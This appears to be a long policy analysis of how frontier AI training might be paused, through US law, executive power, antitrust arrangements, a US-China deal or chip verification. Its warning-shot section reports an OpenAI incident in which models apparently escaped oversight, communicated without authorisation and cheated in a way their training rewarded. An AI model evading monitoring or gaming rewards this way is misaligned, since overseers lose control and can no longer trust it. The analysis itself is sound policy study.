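Anthropic announced its pretraining delay six days after the Axios report, but there is no public evidence that staff pressure prompted it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July had not asked for a stop. A walkout over one model would put much more pressure on managers, although employees who left could join a less cautious rival. Staff alarm is more likely to produce a coordinated pause if it spreads through several companies at once, as the July statement did.

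### Do warning shots lead to halts?

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming incident, short of catastrophe, that changes what people are willing to do. Many people who think a pause is possible expect a warning shot to come first. They argue that politicians and executives rarely act on forecasts alone, and that an incident would make the danger concrete while there was still time to act. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot".

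The incident changed what companies were willing to do. OpenAI suspended some of its training, and less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Amodei cited it when he called for slower progress.

The political response was weaker. On 23 July two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let US officials order companies to shut down models that threaten human life or the economy, according to Lieu's office. The posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026), so the incident probably helped the sponsors promote a bill they had already written. A White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, was monitoring the situation. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and planned a Senate investigation, but the IAPP,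 an association of privacy professionals, thought an AI safety law was unlikely before the November election.

A warning may also come too late. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, stress that OpenAI missed several chances to notice the activity. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting in late May and the alert on 19 July. If METR is right that time horizons double every 3.6 months, the length of tasks that AI systems can do grows by about 40% in that time. Governments usually take much longer than eight weeks to pass a law. If Amodei is right that a similar swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months, a government that takes a year to respond to the first incident could fail to act before a far worse one.

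Some people will conclude from an attack that their side needs stronger AI. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to analyse the break-in, but the models' safety guardrails blocked much of the work, so it switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI believes that "many external models, including open-source ones", will soon have comparable abilities, and that advanced models should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Someone who accepts both claims could easily oppose a halt, because defenders would stop getting better models while attackers caught up. This objection is strongest against a halt that leaves out China. It is weaker when the danger comes from a developer's own model, because training a more capable one could make the problem worse.

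Rivals can also blame an incident on the company where it happened. Anthropic at first pointed to its own guardrails, although Amodei later urged every developer to treat the incident as its own. There are good reasons to agree with him. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) also mentions incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Meta, however, attributed its incident to a configuration error by an outside testing company. Such a local explanation may be true, but it also lets other developers continue training.

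An incident would be more likely to halt training at several companies if investigators traced it to a practice those companies share. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that the training had rewarded some of the cheating. Other leading developers also use reinforcement learning, so their models might learn the same behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and submit the most serious to deeper, independent investigation. If investigators found the same cause at three companies, each would find it much harder to argue that only its rivals needed to stop.

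## Could the US government stop training at home?

Congress could stop frontier training in the United States by passing a law, which would need either President Donald Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Neither looks likely before the next president takes office in January 2029, unless a serious incident changes many minds. No one else in Washington has clear legal authority to order a halt, but the administration has a lot of informal influence. In late 2026, three rival companies reportedly suspended one kind of research at the administration's request.

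| Route | Who decides | How fast it could work | What could block it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act of Congress | House, Senate and president | Weeks after a disaster, otherwise a year or more | A veto, or 41 senators |
| Emergency or defence powers | President | Days | A court ruling that Congress never gave the president this power |
| Limits on chips or energy | Commerce Department, utility regulators, local councils | Months to years | Developers already have large stocks of chips |
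| Terms in federal contracts | Each agency | Weeks to months | Companies can turn down the work |
| State law | Legislature and governor | Most of a year | Federal law, the courts, or developers moving their training elsewhere |
| Informal request | President or an agency | Days to weeks | A company can refuse |

### The bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The act is the only one of the main AI bills that would stop frontier training at every developer.

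*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary by the bill's two sponsors, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. It also describes a temporary pause on developing "advanced AI", which would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution.

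The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Current models arguably fit that definition already, in which case the permanent ban would cover products now on sale. The pause would last until the agency had written its rules, so even a president who disliked the bill would have a reason to set the agency up quickly.

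Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. But *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Effect on training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley (Republican) | Make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing | No general halt |
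| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, March 2026 | Sanders, with Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) in the House | Pause construction of new data centers | Slower growth in computing power |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Trahan (Democrat) and Obernolte (Republican) | Require independent checks and incident reports | An updated version could pause particular models |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown | Could shut down particular models |
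| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Sanders and Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Halt at all developers |

The bipartisan bills target individual models. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could fine a company up to $20 million a day for refusing an emergency order to shut down a model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company that defied an order for a year would owe up to $7.3 billion, about a quarter of the $30 billion that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in September. A rich developer might therefore choose to pay.

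The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than $100 million of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. It would not cover a start-up that had not yet sold anything, however capable its model.

The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license independent organisations to check developers' work. The under secretary would have 180 days to write each of three main sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill reserves its emergency powers for "catastrophic risk", which starts at around 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, so those powers would apply to a similar incident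 only if officials thought something much worse could follow.

### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan writes that she is updating the FRONTIER Act to address recursive self-improvement. Her new version would put independent evaluators inside the largest developers and let the government pause models when a developer fails to reduce a catastrophic risk adequately.

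Even this narrower power is subject to the president's veto. If every member votes, an override takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, and most bills need 60 senators to come to a vote. Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year, such as a defence or spending bill, which Trump would find harder to veto. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, raises this possibility in AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) and thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect. Mills was talking about AI regulation in general. After the election, Democratic leaders described plans on electricity prices, independent testing and liability for harm, but none for a halt to training.

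Committee chairs can make executives testify under oath without the president's approval, and Casar has already called for such testimony. Hearings could bring out evidence that makes a halt easier to pass later, though they cannot stop a training run. Congress can move quickly when it is frightened. It passed the Patriot Act, and President Bush signed it, within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

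### What the president could order

A president could announce a halt in a day, but it might not survive in court. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the legal limits on restricting AI research, likewise concludes that authority must come from Congress. It cites the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying research. Under that law, information about nuclear weapon design can be secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory.

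Existing emergency laws are poorly suited to halting training. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies prioritize government orders and allocate scarce materials, and President Biden used it in 2023 to demand reports on large training runs. Using it to direct chips away from those runs altogether would stretch the law much further. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act deals with foreign threats and property in which foreigners have an interest, so it would not obviously apply to an American company training a model for itself. The Supreme Court has also said since 2022 that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic importance. An emergency order might still stop training for a few weeks while judges considered it, if the companies obeyed.

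The Trump administration has gone further than its written powers suggest. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess new models before release. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) stresses that the order gives the government no authority to block a launch. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the National Security Agency (NSA) sometimes slows unreleased ones. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration has not published its framework.

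Companies presumably go along because the government is a customer, controls export licences and could cause them problems in other ways. The known interventions concern model releases, and delaying a release does not stop training.

### Chips, energy and contracts

The US government's strongest powers over AI hardware apply at the border. The Commerce Department can tighten export licences quickly, but these don't affect chips that are already in American data centers. The president can restrict imports on national security grounds, including imports from Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from. But the Commerce Department must investigate first, which can take up to 270 days. Developers could still train on the chips they have after such a restriction, though they couldn't expand as fast.

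Limits on energy and construction have the same weakness, though they are popular. Towns and counties in states including Missouri, Indiana and Georgia have passed temporary bans on data center construction since August 2025, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. In November, voters in ten states voted on more than 40 local measures on data centers and, by Trahan's account, chose limits in all but one. Many of these voters were probably thinking about electricity bills, so the results are weak evidence of support for a training halt.

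An agency could also refuse to buy from companies that train above a certain threshold. This needs no new law if the agency can connect the condition to what it is buying. But the developers have many private customers, and agencies that use their models would lose access.

### Could a state do it?

Many leading developers are based in California, so a state law halting training there could have national effects. No state law goes nearly that far. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York has passed its RAISE Act. Both mainly require developers to publish safety plans, assess risks and report incidents (within 72 hours in New York), as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. Illinois has passed the first law requiring annual independent safety audits.

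California's governor signed SB 53 about nine months after it was introduced. A state ban on training would probably take longer and would certainly end up in court, because the Constitution limits how far a state can burden business in other states. Developers could also move the work to data centers elsewhere.

Federal politicians may prevent states from regulating AI at all. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate struck out by 99 votes to 1. The White House then failed to attach the ban to a defence bill and told the Justice Department to challenge state laws instead. Its 2026 policy framework would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). A Democratic Congress is less likely to agree to that, but Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*,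 expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard while the patchwork of state laws continues.

### The White House accord and Trump's changing tone

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

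1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal duties, and nothing in its four layers requires anyone to stop training. A board committee could decide to suspend a run to fix a problem, but its decision would apply only to that company. Trump called the document "morally binding", and it says laws might eventually follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

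Two weeks before the signing, Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, 2026). On 4 October he announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

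Trump became more willing to admit that AI is dangerous, but he did not come to support binding rules. His administration's actions changed more than his speeches did. Officials who secretly review unreleased models evidently believe that some of these models are dangerous. After an incident, those officials might persuade the president more easily than Congress could.

### Why rivals could break the law by pausing together

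Without a government order, the companies would have to agree among themselves, which is legally risky. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement to limit output like price fixing, which is illegal regardless of its benefits. Executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

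A safety motive might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agreed to pause. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that an industry may not decide for itself that competition is too dangerous. Agreements to slow research can also lead to antitrust suits. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. AI companies could reply that they were setting a safety standard, which courts judge more leniently, and that a pause in training takes no existing product off the market. Nobody has tested that argument in court, and few executives would want to be the first to try it.

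The government could remove the risk in several ways:

- Congress could order each company to stop, so that no agreement would be necessary, or exempt safety agreements from antitrust law.
- The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies that follow it a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It would have to tie a training pause to national defence.
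- The Justice Department could issue a business review letter stating that it did not intend to sue. The letter would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

The companies get less protection if the government merely brings them together. The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly on safety standards, and prosecutors are unlikely to object to meetings that the president arranged. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that informal approval by officials does not excuse an illegal agreement. Antitrust law does allow the companies to lobby together for a law that would make them all stop.

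### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

A government can also ask each company separately, without needing an agreement between them. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that they had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause the work and to confine any further research to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

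In their joint statement of 5 December, the two companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. The next day, VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied, while Reuters reported that all three had. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the Reuters account, according to which Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October and Google had brought its work almost to a standstill in November. The Reuters account relies on anonymous sources, but it is probably right because it is more specific than VandeHei's.

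If so, the government got three fierce competitors to stop the same research within a few months, without a law or a public order. But the case is a small one, since cryptography research brings in little revenue, whereas frontier training produces the models that these companies sell. The companies had also warned of the danger themselves, and a developer that thought its own safeguards were good enough would probably resist a request to stop training far more.

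The NSA does not seem content to rely on goodwill either. It is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking work and give the agency a first look at important findings. Even these rules would apply only to companies within its reach. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

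## Could the United States and China agree on a halt?

The United States and China could agree on a halt, but they probably won't in the next year or two. Both governments would have to fear losing control of AI about as much as they fear losing the race, and each would need a good chance of catching the other cheating. In 2026 they agreed to discuss AI risks, set up a hotline for AI incidents and keep humans involved in major military decisions. By early December neither had publicly proposed a limit on its own frontier training.

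### Why both might race even if both prefer a halt

Suppose each government must either halt frontier training or continue it. The invented numbers below show how much each outcome is worth, first to the United States and then to China.

| | China halts | China continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States halts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both governments prefer a mutual halt, worth 3 to each, to a race, worth 1 to each. But if China halts, the United States gets 4 by continuing and 3 by halting. If China continues, the United States gets 1 by continuing and 0 by halting. The same payoffs apply to China. Each country therefore does better by continuing whatever the other does, so they race.

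Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies and reported that American developers and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead in frontier AI.

Suppose the two governments sign an agreement, and each has a chance *d* of catching the other's cheating early enough to resume training without falling behind. A government that cheats and isn't caught in time gets 4, and one that is caught in time ends up in a race, worth 1. Cheating on a partner who complies is therefore worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*, on average. Complying is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice once *d* is above one third.

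Each side must also consider that the other might cheat. If the United States thinks the probability that China will comply is *q*, complying is worth 3*q* + *d*(1 − *q*) to the United States, and cheating is worth (4 − 3*d*)*q* + (1 − *q*). Complying is better when *q* is above (1 − *d*)/(2*d*).

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | How likely the other side's compliance must seem |
| --- | --- |
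| Below 33% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 40% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 6% |

With these payoffs, governments that are good at detecting cheating need very little trust. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts want a deal resembling nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides. The 1963 nuclear test ban shows why verification matters. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections.

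A shared fear of losing control also changes the result. Suppose both governments believe that frontier training by anyone causes each of them expected damage of 2. A mutual halt is still worth 3, but continuing alone is now worth 2, a race −1 and halting alone −2. Each government now prefers to halt if it expects the other to halt, even if it has no way to detect cheating. It still prefers to race if it expects the other to race, so each has to convince the other that it shares the fear.

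Both governments would have to worry about losing control of AI before they would agree to a halt. If only the United States worries, China still does better by continuing to train frontier models, whether or not the United States stops. Knowing this, the United States continues too.

All of this assumes that both sides prefer a mutual halt to a race, but a government that expects to win may prefer the race. If American leaders value a race at 3.5 because they think they would win it, they will not agree to stop under any inspection system. Trump seems to lean this way. The day after Amodei published his September essay, Trump played down calls for the government to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

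### What the governments have agreed and proposed

Of the main official measures of 2026, only the American export controls are aimed at training, and they restrict only one side's.

| Measure | Who is behind it | Does it concern training? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | United States and China | Officials could discuss training, but have announced no commitments |
| Channel for AI incidents | United States and China | No |
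| Human involvement in major military actions | United States and China | No, only how armed forces use AI |
| Limits on chip sales and remote access to chips | United States | Yes, they reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Britain | Not directly |

After Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared. In July, Beijing again said it was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed on AI (Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026)).

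The White House confirmed the dialogue in September, during Xi Jinping's state visit. Its fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and an agreement to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

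The hotline could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, a quick call might convince Beijing that the attack was an accident. Regular reports of such incidents could also show each government that the other is struggling to control its models, which could create a shared fear. But the hotline doesn't require either government to stop a training run.

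The Chinese account of the September meeting is similar but puts more weight on misuse. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue and jointly prevent "the misuse and abuse of AI" (PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026)). Misuse usually means people using AI to do harm, which governments can act against without limiting training. Xi also said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

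Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This broadens a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such an agreement is easier to accept than a halt because neither side has to give up a more capable model.

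The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade may take up much of that meeting, since their tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

The United States tightened its export controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. It already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and Bessent said the best chip Chinese buyers could license was still Nvidia's second-tier H200. Chinese developers could get around these limits by renting computing power abroad, so the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop them from doing this through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). Overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand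 and Brazil need additional licenses. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes the rule as the latest step to limit China's ability to train its best models on American chips.

On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek a wider agreement called the "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. None of these limits training, though a promise of human oversight could do so if the members agreed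 that AI must not build its own successors unsupervised.

Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain is therefore unlikely to set an example by first restricting its own developers, which include London-based Google DeepMind.

### A draft agreement from MIRI

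The most detailed plan for a halt by both countries comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. In November 2025, four of its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty with commentary.

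The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement. The council could admit other powerful states, and any country could join the agreement itself. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could change the rules quickly. They expect most countries to follow the two powers, some because they come to share the fear, and others to gain security or access to AI infrastructure or to avoid sanctions.

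Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban's threshold would be about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute and a tenth of the European Union's threshold. The ban would also cover new versions of models trained with much less compute than GPT-4, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods keep making models of any given size more capable.

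To enforce the limits, members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take only 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for requiring approval, but about five years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for the ban. Small unregistered clusters could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but could not easily break the ban.

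Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might handle part of the verification. The United States and China would also be free to check on each other independently, since neither would probably trust a shared inspectorate completely.

Members would also restrict research into better training methods, which reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls threefold each year. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

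Members would first restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. If one of those countries still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. That wording could include sabotage or military force, so a member government might have to decide whether to attack another country over a data center.

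The researchers don't expect anyone to sign all of this at once, so they propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. Arms control agreements have developed in much the same way. Each early stage would carry little risk and let each side see whether the other keeps its word. The September dialogue and hotline could be such early steps, although neither government has presented them that way.

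The draft has major drawbacks, many of which Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could reveal secrets, and investors would lose money. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor researchers. The halt might last for decades, until scientists broadly agreed that they could build superintelligence safely.

The draft is also getting out of date. It mainly restricts training and would let people keep using existing models. But Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments must also restrict how people use it, which requires more intrusive inspections. Models now do a growing share of research at the leading developers, so two governments adopting the draft in 2027 might need those additional controls from the start.

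### What would China do if the United States stopped?

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks the United States should find out by stopping first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, sets out the group's plan:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious.
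2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless, resume as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

The deal could be the MIRI draft or the group's own Plan A, published in July. Semafor describes Plan A as a temporary pause by both countries on frontier research. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes it as a "verified slowdown" that would spread development over perhaps a decade. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so a slowdown by the United States alone would not be enough.

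The plan depends on China's leaders wanting a halt but doubting that the United States would comply. In the payoff table, an American pause would raise China's estimate of *q*, the chance that the other side will comply. Some evidence suggests that Chinese leaders worry about AI. Besides Xi's remark about human control, Castillo and Chan report that the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. But a government that wants more control over domestic AI may still want to win the race against other countries.

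A pause is a convincing signal only if it requires a sacrifice. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so Beijing has little reason to see it as one. A national pause would be much more convincing, but it would erode the American lead, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

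Six months is very little time to negotiate a treaty. The talks that led to the 1963 nuclear test ban took almost five years. The plan could still work if China informally paused training during the talks, as the nuclear powers did with their tests in late 1958. If China kept training, the United States would probably have to decide whether to resume long before the talks ended.

Amodei, who opposes a pause, wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He believes a Chinese lead would be very dangerous, and the controls would lengthen the American lead, giving developers more room to slow down. He assumes that China will cooperate on safety while the United States restricts its access to chips.

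The events of 2026 partly support him. China agreed to the hotline while the controls were in force, and Xi accepted the limit on military AI three days after the United States tightened them. But these agreements required China to give up very little. Agreeing to a halt while behind in both chips and models would be a far greater sacrifice, especially if the halt later collapsed, because the United States could then restart with much more computing power.

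Beijing's reaction to Amodei's September essay also suggests that China is less likely to accept a slowdown if it is combined with export controls. Amodei had asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The spokesman was objecting to an attempt to hold China back, so his answer is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to equal limits on both countries.

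Some Chinese academics are more hopeful. In an analysis published after the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". In another analysis, the university recognised that a pause like the one Anthropic had discussed in June would require effective verification and the participation of both countries. It also treated the proposal as part of Anthropic's long-term effort to build a safety narrative, so even readers who understand the logic of a joint halt may suspect a commercial motive.

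Sceptics doubt that either government wants to stop. The Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech (IGP, 2026) argues that an effective moratorium would need every government and every computer company to comply, and that many don't want one. MIRI answers that a determined coalition led by the two powers could bring in or suppress the others. That might work against a country that depends on imported chips, but it doesn't help if China itself refuses.

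Chinese behaviour gives the sceptics some support. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China is trying to build its own chip industry. A country preparing for a long competition would do this, but so would one that expects more American sanctions. Xi has also promoted China as a pioneer of open-source AI, and a halt would be hard to reconcile with the free spread of models and methods.

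A government that secretly wanted a halt might say much the same things in public, to avoid weakening its position before talks. The United States could learn more by asking in the new dialogue whether China would stop training above a given threshold if American developers did the same. There is no public sign that either government has asked the other.

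## How much work could continue in secret or outside the agreement?

A government that signed a halt could probably do some forbidden training in secret, but matching the largest known runs would take tens of thousands of hidden chips. More training could continue among developers outside the agreement. If only the United States stopped, Chinese developers could keep training. They are about three months behind the best American models on the market, though they would probably need longer than that to catch up. If China stopped too, the next country might be a couple of years behind.

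### What inspectors would have to account for

Frontier training needs many chips, as well as buildings, electricity and staff, and inspectors can look for any of these. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends concentrating on the chips. Only a few companies make them, and secret data centers may be hard to find, especially as several small sites become able to train one model together. Inspectors would subtract the chips they have counted in declared data centers from the total that factories have made, and try to find the rest.

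| Method | What it can show | Available today? | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Partly | Probably miss most smuggling |
| Satellite images | Large sites with unusual cooling equipment | Yes | Good above 10 megawatts, poor below |
| Electricity data | Buildings with a high, constant load | Yes, where meters are good | Good if the utility is honest |
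| Random inspections | Whether a building holds undeclared chips | Yes, if governments allow them | Depends on the number of visits |
| Power meters at declared sites | Whether chips are training a model | In simulation only | Catch at least 87% of runs in simulation |
| Devices on chips | Where a chip is and what it is doing | Not securely enough | Unknown |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Anything that insiders know | Yes | Unknown |

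### Chip records

New chips are easier to track. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every AI chip from the factory to the data center, partly because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the others are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. With more work, investigators could probably trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Even then, they might know a chip's owner but not its location.

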